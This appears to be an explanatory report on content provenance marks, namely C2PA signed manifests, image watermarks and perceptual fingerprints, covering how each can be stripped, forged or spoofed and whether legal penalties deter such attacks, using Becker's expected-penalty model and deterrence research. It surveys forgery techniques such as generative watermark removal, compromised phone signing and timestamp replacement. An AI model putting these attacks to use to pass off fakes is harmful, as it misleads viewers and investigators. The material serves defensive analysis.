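# Legal Penalties and Imperfect Technical Marks in Content Provenance

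## What are provenance marks, and what can they show?

A provenance mark is a technical signal that records where digital content came from or how it was made. Camera makers, news publishers and AI companies attach these marks to images, video, audio and, less successfully, text, so that people can trace a clip to its source or tell a photograph from a synthetic picture. People can remove or forge the marks. Governments have still begun to back them with legal penalties, as they long ago did with banknotes and signatures. How much the penalties add depends first on what the marks can do without them.

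The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that grew out of projects at Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft, publishes an open standard for signed provenance records. Its guidance for implementers gives the example of Alice, a photojournalist who photographs an important event with a camera that supports the standard. The camera writes a signed record of the capture into the image file. Alice then edits the picture to bring out detail, and her editing program adds a record of the edit. Bob, who works for a news publisher, reads these records before he licenses the photograph. He builds it into a larger composed image, and his software computes an identifying code from the result, adds the code to a new record and signs that record too. The publisher stores a copy of the records in a database that several news organisations share.

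Then the image reaches social media. Nobody means any harm, but the platform's software does not support the standard, so it drops the records when it resizes the picture. Charlie, an ordinary reader, sees an image with no provenance. He submits it through a browser plug-in to the news organisations' lookup service, which finds a matching image by its code and returns the stored records. Charlie compares the two pictures by eye and reads the history. He could do this because he chose to check and the publisher had kept a copy.

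*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a study for Microsoft (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), divides the available technology into three kinds, two of which were used on Alice's photograph. Signed metadata is stored in the file alongside the content. A watermark is a slight change to the pixels or sound of the content itself. In this report, "watermark" means an imperceptible signal unless the word "visible" comes before it. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the content and compares with a database of known items. Fingerprinting doesn't change the file, so a fingerprint is a "mark" only in a loose sense.

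### Content Credentials

Content Credentials is the public name for provenance records that follow the C2PA standard. Each record is called a manifest and has three parts: assertions, which are statements about the image such as the camera model, the location or the edits; a claim, which lists the assertions; and a digital signature on the claim. In version 2.3 of its specification, C2PA (2026) describes how a camera assembles these parts.

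The camera first runs the image data through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. Changing one pixel produces a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second image with the same one. The camera stores the hash among the assertions. The calculation skips the part of the file where the manifest will go. The camera then lists the assertions in the claim and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key signed this claim, but cannot use the public key to sign anything new. If someone later alters the picture, its hash no longer matches the stored one, and if they also alter the stored hash, the signature check fails.

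A public key does not identify its owner, so the standard uses the same system that web browsers use to recognise websites. A certificate authority checks an applicant and issues a certificate that ties the public key to a named signer. C2PA (2025) keeps a trust list of the authorities whose certificates a checking tool should accept, and runs a conformance programme for the products that sign and check. These certificates go to hardware and software, so the signer that Charlie sees is likely to be a camera or an editing program. Alice's name appears only if someone adds an optional identity assertion, so a manifest may not identify a person to punish.

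A validation tool runs the process in reverse and grades the manifest. A manifest is "Well-Formed" if its contents follow the rules of the format. It is "Valid" if the signature also matches, the certificate was in date and the tool finds no sign that its issuer has revoked it. It is "Trusted" if the certificate also traces back to an authority on the tool's list. Separately, the tool hashes the image again and compares the result with the hash in the manifest. The trust list matters because anyone can set up a private certificate authority and sign with it, and only the list stops such signatures from counting as Trusted. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) reports that many tools do not properly check for revoked certificates.

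If every check succeeds, Charlie knows that the holder of a particular key signed these statements about this file, and that nobody has since changed the statements or the file. He does not know whether the statements are true, because a signer can lie and a thief can sign with a stolen key. A viewer can also be misled without anyone lying, since a camera pointed at a staged scene, or at a good print of a synthetic image, will sign an accurate record of a real exposure. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that the check also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. C2PA disclaims any judgment on whether provenance data is true. The signature gives the viewer a named party to believe or disbelieve, which is much more useful when that party is a newspaper with a reputation than when it is an unfamiliar app.

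A missing manifest shows even less. Screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes strip manifests, and the C2PA standard does not require anyone to attach one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore describes a manifest as evidence when present and "silent when absent". C2PA states in its security guidance that the standard does not protect against complete removal of a manifest.

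### Watermarks

A watermark can survive the screenshot, because whoever copies the picture copies the watermark with it. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the system with which Google has marked more than ten billion images and video frames. It consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes a finished image x and returns a nearly identical image f(x). The decoder takes any image and returns a score for how strongly the watermark appears in it. Training rewards the pair when the decoder scores f(x) high and x low, subject to the limit

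d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

where d measures how different two images look and ε is the largest difference the designers will tolerate. The designers also put images through everyday changes such as cropping, rotation and compression during training, so that the signal outlasts ordinary handling. A larger ε would make the watermark sturdier and easier to see. A longer hidden message would make it more fragile. One version of the system fits 136 bits into an image of 512 by 512 pixels, which is room enough for an identifier that leads to a fuller record elsewhere.

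Unlike a signature check, which passes or fails, watermark detection is statistical. Unmarked images get scores too, and a few of them score high by chance. Gowal and colleagues handle this with a reference set of n images known to carry no watermark. If k of them score at least as high as the image under test, the image receives the p-value

p = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 9,999 reference images score at least as high as the image being tested, p is (4 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.0005. An operator who declares a watermark whenever p is 0.001 or less will wrongly flag at most about one unmarked image in a thousand, provided the reference set resembles the images people submit. Gowal and colleagues used this 0.1 per cent rate in their tests, and they also allow the detector to abstain on unclear cases.

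A false positive rate of one in a thousand may be acceptable when checking a single suspicious image, but it produces many errors at scale. If a platform scans a million images, of which a thousand carry the watermark, a detector that never misses will flag those thousand and about 999 unmarked ones. A stricter threshold reduces the false positives but misses more watermarked images. The p-value is the chance that an unmarked image would score at least as high, but it is easily misread as the chance that the image is human-made. In *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) worry that a professor who is told an essay is 68 per cent likely to contain synthetic text will conclude too confidently that the student cheated. Text is the hardest medium to watermark because prose has less room than a picture for the variation a watermark needs, and computer code has even less.

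Susser and colleagues conclude that watermarks are better suited to measuring how much synthetic content a platform carries than to judging single items. That seems right for measurement, but a penalty requires a finding about one item and one person. They allow that a court could handle such evidence better than most institutions, since experts can explain the statistics and opponents can contest them. Even in court, a positive result would show only that an image probably passed through a particular company's encoder or a good imitation of it. After a negative result, the image could still have come from a generator that doesn't add watermarks, or someone could have removed the watermark.

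### Fingerprints

Fingerprinting uses a soft hash, also called a perceptual hash, which is computed from a coarse version of the content, so a resized or lightly edited copy gives the same hash or a close one. The hash in a manifest changes completely when one pixel changes, which makes it useful for detecting tampering but not for finding edited copies. To find copies, the operator stores the soft hashes of known items in a database, computes the soft hash of each new item and looks for near matches. Online services already use hash matching to find known illegal and harmful images.

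The method finds only what someone has registered, so it misses a new fake whose maker did not register it. It also produces false matches, and Gowal and colleagues note that these become more frequent as the database grows. C2PA recommends that a person review the matches, as Charlie did. Young and colleagues recommend the same. They regard fingerprints as an aid to investigators and would not base a public verdict on them.

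The three methods support one another. A watermark can carry an identifier that retrieves a lost manifest from a database, and a fingerprint in that manifest can then reveal whether someone copied the watermark from another image. Young and colleagues examined 60 possible combinations of results from the three checks for a file generated and signed on secure servers. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all 20 required a manifest, either attached to the file or recovered through the watermark, whose hash matched the file exactly. Any resizing breaks that match. Checks can also contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes an image with a valid manifest that doesn't mention AI and a watermark that indicates AI origin, a conflict that tools miss when they check the two separately.

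### Hard to forge, or hard to remove

Susser and colleagues distinguish traditional watermarks, like those in banknotes, which indicate authenticity and should be hard to forge, from watermarks on AI output, which indicate the opposite and should be hard to remove. The requirements differ because someone passing off a synthetic image as a news photograph would want to add a camera's signature and remove the generator's watermark. Removing the credentials from a genuine photograph would not help them.

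Signatures and AI watermarks also have opposite technical requirements, since a signature should break when anyone alters the file and a watermark should survive alteration. Content Credentials can authenticate camera images or label AI-generated ones, because both cameras and image generators can attach a manifest. The design is strong for authentication, at least while signers guard their keys, but weak for labeling AI output, because a deceiver can delete the manifest. Susser and colleagues observe that deletion would stop helping deceivers only if viewers treated unmarked content as suspect, which would require honest people to mark nearly everything they publish.

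The asymmetry has exceptions. A politician caught on a genuine recording might want it to look synthetic, and could forge an AI mark or remove the camera's signature to help achieve this. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal attack" for making genuine content appear AI-generated or AI-generated content appear genuine. A system designed only to stop people from passing off AI-generated content as genuine will be vulnerable to people who pass off genuine content as AI-generated.

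### Three legal tools

Laws can require marks, protect them from removal, or punish the deception itself. A disclosure duty requires someone to mark or label AI-generated content. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, places this duty on providers, the companies that supply AI systems. A removal ban forbids people to remove or alter an existing mark, as Chinese rules on synthetic media do. Penalties for deception don't depend on a mark, so a man who clones a voice to trick a bank into a transfer commits fraud whether or not the recording carried a watermark.

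These tools reach different people. Disclosure duties apply before any harm occurs and fall mainly on companies, which can be found and made to pay. They do little about a person who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and use without the maker's control, with the marking switched off or absent. A removal ban covers users who strip marks, but it has to distinguish intentional removal from routine processing, such as the platform's in Alice's story. Penalties for deception come afterwards, when a court can weigh the person's intent and the resulting damage. Susser and colleagues report that many legal scholars came to prefer this later enforcement after seeing automated copyright controls block lawful uses along with unlawful ones.

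These tools all work only if the authorities can find the culprit, and defeating a mark makes that harder. Removing a watermark takes away the viewer's warning and perhaps the investigator's best lead, while a forged signature can point the investigator to someone else. Young and colleagues list deterrence among the possible benefits of marking, though in their internal analysis they expected little from any single method for some kinds of harm. What can a penalty add when the person it threatens can defeat the mark?

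## How easily can the marks be removed or forged?

Manifests are the easiest marks to remove, since a screenshot or an ordinary upload is enough. Removing one on purpose takes no more skill than losing it by accident, and an investigator can't tell from the copy alone which happened.

Removing visible watermarks takes slightly more effort, but Young and colleagues consider it easy for novices. They cite press reports from 2025 that Google's Gemini model was very good at erasing these marks and that many tools for removing them from videos made with Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, had appeared online.

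Imperceptible watermarks survive ordinary handling much better. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Alexander Nemecek and colleagues used Meta's Pixel Seal to embed a 256-bit message in 500 synthetic images. They then compressed the images, cropped them or put them through a simulated screenshot. Random guessing gets about half the bits right, and the researchers counted anything above 75 per cent as a detection. In the worst case, a cropped image, the decoder recovered 90.2 per cent of the bits.

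Deliberate attacks can remove watermarks with little visible damage. A competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024 asked entrants to remove watermarks from images without spoiling them. The winners, Shamshad and colleagues, reported in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) that they had removed 95.7 per cent of the watermarks with negligible loss of quality. Such attacks use a generative model to redraw the picture, keeping what a viewer notices but replacing the fine detail that held the signal. The winners were specialists, and their result doesn't show that the same rate would hold for every commercial watermark. But Young and colleagues also cite work in which AI image editing broke watermarks built to withstand conventional distortion. If so, some people will unknowingly remove a watermark while retouching a photograph.

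### Does every watermark have to fail?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argued that it is impossible in principle to make a strong watermark, one that an attacker cannot erase without noticeably damaging the content. They assume that the attacker can tell whether a changed version is still as good as the original, and can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often. They also assume that a long enough series of these changes can lead from any good version to practically any other.

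The attacker starts with the watermarked item, makes a small change, keeps it if the quality holds and discards it otherwise. He repeats this many times. He doesn't need the secret key or even a description of the watermarking method. Eventually the result hardly depends on where he started, so it has almost no connection with the key that produced the original watermark. The chance that the detector still flags it is then limited by

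P(detected) ≤ ε + δ

where ε is the detector's false positive rate and δ measures how much the result still depends on the starting point. As the attacker continues, δ shrinks towards zero. The operator could catch the altered item more often only by accepting a higher ε. Zhang and colleagues used the attack against three text watermarks and removed them with little loss of quality. They expected the assumptions to become easier to meet as AI improves, because judging a good answer is usually easier than producing one.

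Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) tested those assumptions on text in *Sandcastles in the Storm* and found them much less secure. Every text still bore traces of its origin after hundreds of edits, so δ was shrinking slowly. The best automatic judges of quality were right only 77 per cent of the time. The attack removed the watermark in 26 per cent of cases, but in only 10 per cent after human reviewers excluded damaged texts. For images, the theory now favours the attacker more. Nemecek and colleagues cite a proof by Zhao and colleagues that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible watermarks.

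The impossibility argument concerns what a patient attacker can eventually do, but it doesn't usefully estimate the effort required. A watermark that fails against such an attacker may still stop someone who would give up after ten minutes. That protection weakens when specialists turn their methods into tools that others can use. One commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, reported in August 2026 that a search for "C2PA" in Google's app store returned more apps for removing AI watermarks than for signing pictures, though this doesn't show how well the apps worked.

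### False watermarks

Forging a watermark is harder than removing one, at least when the operator keeps the method secret, because a forger has to produce a signal that the decoder will accept rather than just disrupt an existing one. Young and colleagues say that moving a watermark from one item to another is difficult with conventional signal processing but possible with machine learning. Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*. They copied the watermark from a single image onto unrelated real images, using a different image generator from the one that made the watermarked image.

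If a forger copies a watermark that carries an identifier, the original picture's record can expose the forgery. A watermark that indicates only "AI-generated" can't be checked this way. Public detectors also help attackers, who can submit many variations of a picture and learn from the answers what the detector responds to. Young and colleagues therefore recommend additional safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company opens its detector to everyone. A detector restricted to trusted investigators would be safer, but ordinary viewers couldn't use it.

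### Cameras that sign false pictures

Camera makers had trouble with signed photographs long before C2PA. According to DIYPhotography's *What is Content Authenticity in photos, and why does it matter?*, the Russian security firm ElcomSoft announced in 2010 that it had broken Canon's system for proving that photographs were unmodified. It did the same to Nikon's in 2011 and published ridiculous images that passed validation.

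Nikon added C2PA support to its Z6 III camera in August 2025, and the first reported flaw followed within about a week. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera could sign a picture containing material from a camera without C2PA enabled. Nikon, which had released the feature as a beta, replied that it was investigating. Adam Horshack, who had found the flaw, then got the camera to sign an AI-generated image by using an ordinary shooting function that didn't check where its material came from. Z System User's *Content Inauthentication* called the procedure convoluted and said most people wouldn't attempt it, which is probably right, but it didn't require a laboratory or breaking the cryptography.

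Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, reported that Google's Pixel Camera app had achieved Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating that C2PA's conformance programme then defined. In August 2026 the security researcher David Buchanan nevertheless published an AI-generated picture that a public checking tool accepted as an unedited photograph from this app. He also posted a video that no camera had captured, and YouTube labelled it "captured with a camera".

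In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) describes taking control of a phone's operating system through a security flaw and having its security chip sign files of his choosing, without extracting the signing keys stored there. Google's servers require evidence that a phone is running official, up-to-date software before they issue signing keys. A phone that its owner has openly unlocked fails this check, but one that an attacker has taken over through a flaw can pass because the official software is still installed.

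In January 2026, Young and colleagues had called secure signing "relatively tractable" on current mobile devices, where the system can detect that an owner has taken control. They considered it especially hard on personal computers, because the owner can alter any program on the machine. Buchanan's result weakens that distinction for Android.

The skill needed for forgery fell quickly. Buchanan began with a low-cost hardware attack that took expert knowledge, but by the time he published, free software could take over fully updated Pixels with one click. Google can repair software flaws, but Buchanan argues that most hardware flaws will remain in the phones already sold. A security update did stop his technique on one cheap Samsung model. On the forum, one participant added that forgers wouldn't need their own compromised phone if somebody else ran one as a paid signing service. They would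 then only need to upload a file, though nobody has reported such a service.

Buchanan says the relevant parties had at least 90 days' notice of the problems. On the day he published, the camera label disappeared from his YouTube video, apparently because Google removed it by hand. He posted another video. Neither Google nor C2PA appears to have answered him publicly.

The Pixel's privacy design also limits what an investigator could learn from a forgery. The phone gives every picture its own key and certificate, so that nobody can use the signatures to connect a photographer's pictures with one another or with the photographer (Google, 2025). This protects a forger as well as it protects someone who documents police violence, and withdrawing the certificate of one forged picture does not invalidate the forger's next one.

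A much simpler attack is to photograph a synthetic picture on a screen, which doesn't require breaking the camera's security. Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS calls this a "common attack" in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026). YouTube acknowledges on its help page, in a passage quoted on Hacker News, that a video of a screen might receive the camera label, and says it expects manufacturers to develop ways to detect such videos.

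Apple has tried to block the attacks on software with Reference Image, a feature announced in September 2026 for the iPhone 18 Pro. The camera sensor signs the raw pixel data before they leave the hardware, so control of the operating system should not be enough to get a false picture signed. Apple's servers later check the signature and analyse whether the data look like the output of an Apple sensor. If a sensor's pictures drift too far from what the hardware should produce, Apple can revoke all of that sensor's pictures. Gregory points out that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether the analysis checks for photographs of screens. Buchanan, writing before the launch, had predicted that Apple's control over its hardware might push attackers towards photographing screens.

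### Weaknesses in the standard

Revoking a certificate should limit the damage after a camera signs something false. Nikon revoked the certificate that Horshack had used in November 2025. Months later, Enis Golaszewski and colleagues found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature on Horshack's AI image as valid, while another tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Both tools conformed to the standard, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

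C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy, since an online query about a certificate can reveal what somebody is looking at. It also forbids the main alternative, in which tools download a list of revoked certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues think this ban is a mistake because a list would protect privacy better than online queries do.

Their study includes the first formal-methods analysis of C2PA's core protocols. The researchers modeled the protocols mathematically and analyzed them with a program called the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer (CPSA). CPSA starts from what one participant has observed and works out the different sequences of events that could have led to it. It assumes that an attacker can intercept and replace messages but cannot break the cryptography. The researchers used it to check whether a signing device and a checking tool must agree on the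 trusted timestamp, which an outside server supplies as evidence of when a signature existed.

The analysis found that an attacker can replace the timestamp on a signed record, because the timestamp covers the signature but nothing in the record refers back to the timestamp. Checking tools will then display the new date without warning that it may not be the original. This would matter a great deal in a dispute about whether a photograph showed this year's riot or last year's.

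Researchers found more problems when they tested real products. The standard lets a signer exclude parts of a file from the hash, partly so that people can delete private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excluded the location data, and the researchers changed the location on a signed photograph without a conforming tool detecting it. An image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had altered the file. The conformance programme relied largely on companies' reports about their own products and did not examine source code.

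In October 2026 Buchanan extended an exclusion to cover a whole file. He photographed a lottery ticket, signed the photograph with this exclusion in place, and obtained a genuine timestamp. After the draw he edited the picture to show the winning numbers. He reports in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (2026) that none of the checking tools he could find raised a warning. Some file formats need small exclusions to work, so C2PA can't simply abolish them. Buchanan recommends that the standard list the permitted exclusions for each format and require checking tools to enforce the list.

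Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA achieves none of five security goals. That sounds harsher than some of the findings behind it, because C2PA claims only two of the goals, detecting changes to the signed statements and to the protected parts of the file. The researchers added the other three because they consider them essential. Failure on all five also depends on an attacker using a compromised key that checking tools don't reject. But the Nikon case shows that this can happen with a camera anyone can buy, and the researchers' advice against relying on C2PA yet for journalism or legal evidence seems sound.

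C2PA does not appear to have published a reply, but version 2.3 of its specification and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporated some of the team's suggestions. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.4, which C2PA released in April 2026, addressed none of the remaining concerns.

### Using the marks together

Several marks on one file can make up for some of these failures. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations, of which 20 gave high-confidence results. In 16 of those 20, the file still has its manifest and the hash matches. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or wrong, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file.

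The watermark helps when an attacker has swapped in a false manifest and left the picture alone. If the manifest is missing, 22 combinations remain possible, and only two of them give high confidence. These figures count types of result, not how often each occurs. Young and colleagues expect most files to yield no usable provenance until C2PA becomes more common.

The signer's statements can be false even when the result is high-confidence. In five of the 20 combinations, the detector couldn't find the watermark, but the verdict stays the same because the manifest determines it. An attacker could remove the watermark from an AI image, sign the image with a stolen camera certificate and state that a camera captured it. Young and colleagues describe this attack and acknowledge that even a good checking tool may display the false record unless someone has reported the theft and updated the trust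 list. They don't think a conventional offline camera can support high confidence.

If the attacker leaves the watermark in place, the marks contradict each other. Nemecek and colleagues produced this contradiction in their 500 watermarked images by signing each one with a manifest that recorded a human edit and omitted the field for AI origin, an omission the standard permits. All 500 signatures were valid, and the public Content Credentials checking tool displayed an example as human-edited. The tool warned only about the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made the certificate themselves. A certificate from a recognised issuer would have removed that warning.

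The researchers then tried a joint check, which flags any file with an AI watermark and a valid manifest that doesn't disclose AI. It classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including those they had compressed, cropped or put through the simulated screenshot. This is a strong result for a simple measure, but the researchers controlled both the marking and the checking and used only one watermark. The check would also miss any file whose watermark an attacker had removed first.

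People can deceive others without forging a mark. Young and colleagues describe a reversal attack that begins with a genuine photograph, such as one that embarrasses a politician. An ally of the politician opens it in an AI editor and makes a trivial change, perhaps erasing a pebble from the pavement. The editor adds a watermark and signs a manifest that accurately records that AI altered part of the image. When the ally circulates this copy, a simple checking tool finds the watermark and labels the picture AI-generated or AI-modified, and the politician's supporters cite the label as proof that the event never happened.

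A better tool would read the manifest and show the original photograph alongside the altered area, so viewers could see that only the pebble had been removed. This works only if the manifest survives and somebody looks at the details. A ban on removing or falsifying marks wouldn't clearly apply to the ally either, because every mark on the picture is intact and accurate, so the authorities would have to prove the deception itself.

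The table shows the skill each attack takes and the evidence it may leave. That evidence usually concerns a file or a device, so an investigator would need other records to connect it to a person.

| Attack | Skill needed | Trace left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a manifest | None; it often happens by accident | Nothing in the copy; a publisher's database may hold the original record |
| Erasing a visible watermark | Little, with a ready-made tool | An imperceptible watermark may remain |
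| Removing an imperceptible watermark | Specialist knowledge, or little if somebody has packaged the method | Perhaps a slight loss of quality; a stored fingerprint may still match |
| Copying a watermark onto other content | Specialist knowledge and a watermarked example | An identifier may lead to a different picture |
| Photographing a screen | Almost none | A genuine camera signature, and possibly optical signs of the screen |
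| Having a Nikon Z6 III sign false content | Patience and the camera | A certificate that Nikon has revoked but some tools accept |
| Having a Pixel phone sign false content | Expert at first; later, the ability to follow instructions | A single-use certificate that doesn't identify the photographer |
| Replacing a timestamp or altering excluded data | Technical knowledge of the standard | An expert may notice unusual exclusions; a replaced timestamp may leave no sign |
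| Signing an AI image without disclosing AI | Access to a signing tool | The AI watermark, if it survives, contradicts the manifest |
| Making a genuine photograph look AI-generated | Ordinary use of an AI editor | An accurate record of the edit, unless someone strips it |

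## When does a legal penalty deter someone who can defeat a mark?

Most of the attacks described so far cost little money, and several take almost no skill. A penalty can still put people off a cheap forgery if they see a real chance of having to pay it. The economist Gary Becker devised the standard way to work out how large that chance must be. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence when he expects more from it than from the best other use of his time and money. He can't know whether he will get away with it, so Becker weights each outcome by its chance:

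expected utility = p × U(Y − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the chance of punishment, Y is the gain from the offence, F is the punishment converted into money, and U is the value the person places on ending up with a given sum. Someone who neither dreads a small chance of a large loss nor enjoys a gamble regards a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 as exactly as bad as losing $100 for certain. To that person, the offence is worth Y − pF.

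For a person who has to defeat a mark, Y is the gain from the deception, B, minus the cost of defeating the mark, c. He goes ahead when

B > c + pF

The last term, pF, is the expected penalty. B should include only what he gains beyond what he could have earned honestly with the same effort.

In a hypothetical case, a man claims $2,000 from his insurer for a dented car that exists only in an AI-generated photograph. A false camera signature costs him $50, and punishment would cost him $100,000. He stands to gain $1,950 before any penalty, so the expected penalty deters him only if p, the probability of punishment, is at least 1,950/100,000, or 1.95 per cent. If p is 0.1 per cent, the expected penalty is $100 and the fraud is still worth $1,850 to him. Doubling the punishment to $200,000 raises the expected penalty to only $200. Without a higher p, the punishment would have to reach $1.95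 million to deter him.

The penalty would not deter him even if he made a thousand such claims. He could expect about one punishment, costing $100,000, and would spend $50,000 on signatures. He would take in $2 million, unless the first conviction stopped him early.

### What a mark changes

A mark can help by raising c and by leaving evidence that raises p. If a convincing signature cost the man $1,000 instead of $50, a p of 1 per cent would be enough to stop him. With p at 0.1 per cent, the signature would have to cost more than $1,900.

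The cost of defeating a mark, c, is the cost of the cheapest method that works. A camera maker that protects its signing keys better raises c only until it becomes cheaper to photograph a screen. The cost can also fall suddenly when someone packages an expert attack as a tool, as happened with Google's Pixel phones. Until someone repairs the flaw, pF has to rise by as much as c fell to maintain the same deterrence.

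The effect on p is harder to see because p is several chances multiplied together. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, breaks it into the chance that the authorities apprehend the offender, the chance that they then prosecute him, the chance that a court convicts him and the chance that it imposes a sanction. For online deception it is useful to split the first of these further. Suppose that somebody notices 20 per cent of forgeries, that investigators identify the forger in 10 per cent of those cases, that he is within reach of the courts in 25 per cent of the cases that remain, and that 20 per cent of these end in punishment. Multiplying the four gives

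0.20 × 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.001

which is the 0.1 per cent of the insurance example. These are invented figures too, but none of them looks absurdly low, and together they leave the forger almost safe.

A mark mainly affects the chance that a forgery is noticed and the chance that the forger is identified. A watermark that contradicts a camera signature can get a forgery noticed, and an identifier in the watermark might lead to the account that generated the picture. If such evidence raised identification from 10 to 50 per cent and changed nothing else, p would reach only 0.5 per cent. If it also raised the share of forgeries noticed from 20 to 80 per cent, p would be 2 per cent, just above the man's threshold. The mark would then deter him far more than doubling the penalty would, without making the forgery any harder.

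Someone who removes a mark cleanly leaves an investigator little evidence, whereas a forger has to leave the forged signature in the file because people need to find it. Investigators can use that signature as evidence, though if it was made with a Pixel's single-use certificate, it may not identify the forger.

A new penalty also doesn't add its full amount if the person already faces another. The man in the example is committing insurance fraud, and the $100,000 is the penalty he already faces for that if he gets caught. A further $10,000 for forging the mark would raise his expected penalty by $10. A separate penalty for tampering could matter more where the deception itself is lawful or hard to prove, since it may be the only penalty he faces.

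### Why the penalty can't simply go up

Becker points out that halving p and doubling F leaves the expected penalty unchanged while saving money on police and courts. If offenders responded only to the product pF, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish those few very severely. He thinks this explains why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance of capture.

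Becker suggests that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems excessive, so raising the penalty F can lower the probability of conviction p. A jury willing to convict the man with the imaginary dent might hesitate if the penalty would ruin him for life.

Another is that people can't pay what they don't have. If the man owns $5,000 and the punishment is a fine, F is in effect $5,000 whatever the statute provides, and p would have to reach 39 per cent to deter him. Prison can punish people who have no money. But Becker values a sentence by the earnings and freedom a person loses, so the same year in prison is a smaller penalty for someone who could earn little outside. The public also has to pay for guards and buildings, whereas a fine brings in revenue.

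Someone in a country that will neither investigate nor extradite him has almost no chance of being punished, so no penalty is large enough to deter him. An established company is much more likely to be caught, because a regulator can test its image generator at any time without first working out who made the pictures.

### Certainty and severity

For a risk-neutral person, raising p by a tenth has the same effect as raising F by a tenth. Real offenders seem to respond much more to p. Drawing on Nagin's 2013 survey of the research, the US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) calls the certainty of capture "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Nagin later put the finding more narrowly, writing that the evidence concerns the certainty of apprehension and does not show that making prison more certain after an arrest would deter anyone.

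Nagin relies on five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. In Richmond, Virginia, prosecutors took gun crimes by people with felony records to the federal courts, where sentences were much longer, and a comparison with other cities found no apparent deterrent effect. In Florida, offenders face adult courts and heavier punishment from the age of 18, but researchers could not find a clear drop in offending at that age. In a national survey, young men put the chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher once they counted as adults, but there was no convincing sign that they committed fewer crimes. California's "three strikes" law, which threatened 25 years or more for a third serious offence, did have an effect. Arrests were about 20 per cent lower among people with two strikes than in a comparable group with one, though the prison costs probably far exceeded the benefit.

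In the fifth study, a randomised trial of people who owed court fines, the imminent threat of even a short jail stay strongly encouraged payment. Nagin concludes that punishment has diminishing returns, so a modest penalty that people expect to face can work, while adding years to a long sentence achieves little or nothing. This evidence suggests that a moderate penalty for forging marks might help a country that has none, but that increasing an already heavy penalty for the underlying fraud would help much less.

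The findings on police are more consistent. Crime on the Mall in Washington fell when terrorism alerts brought more officers there, about 50 per cent more according to anecdotal reports. In Minneapolis, researchers doubled patrols at randomly chosen trouble spots, and calls to the police about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent.

The economists Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reached a similar view in their review, *Criminal Deterrence*. They called the evidence for deterrence mixed overall. They found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to attractive legal work, and far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions. Legal work also belongs in the model, since a better honest income reduces what a person gains by forging.

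Offenders act on the p they perceive, which may differ greatly from the true p. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), a review of research on perceived risk, ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest influence on behaviour, followed by its speed and then its severity. Speed is a particular weakness for online content, because a false video can have its intended effect in an afternoon, while a prosecution may take a year. Nagin is less sure that speed matters, partly because researchers have rarely measured it.

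The formula treats p and F alike, so Becker explains the greater effect of p by arguing that offenders must, on balance, like risk. Someone who likes risk minds a remote chance of ruin less than a likelier chance of a smaller loss. Nagin offers a different explanation that seems more useful here. An arrest alone can cause a person to lose friends, work and standing, whatever the court later decides, so a higher chance of apprehension makes those losses more likely, while a longer sentence barely affects them. Exposure would be disastrous for a press photographer who forged a signature, even without a trial, but someone using an anonymous account has no standing to lose unless somebody connects the account to their name.

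People also tend to overestimate rare dangers. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) reports the argument that even a small change in how likely people think detection is can have a large effect when they believe it is very unlikely. Publicity about a few traced forgeries might therefore deter more people than the formula predicts. Advertising for mark-removal apps could have the opposite effect if people believed it.

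Some researchers think it is a mistake to set certainty against severity. *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) argues that the vast majority of work misses how certainty, severity and speed interact. The formula includes a simple interaction of this kind. An extra $100,000 of punishment adds $100 to the expected penalty when p is 0.1 per cent and $10,000 when p is 10 per cent. Longer sentences might therefore deter people where most offenders get caught, even if a study finds no effect where few do. For marks, this suggests raising p first and only then asking whether F is high enough.

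Punishment can also increase offending. *How Legal Punishment Affects Crime*, by van Rooij, Kuiper and Piquero, lists 13 ways punishment might affect offending, eight of them by increasing it. Nagin's own review found that imprisonment, compared with punishments outside prison, either made no difference to later offending or slightly increased it.

### Does street crime resemble online deception?

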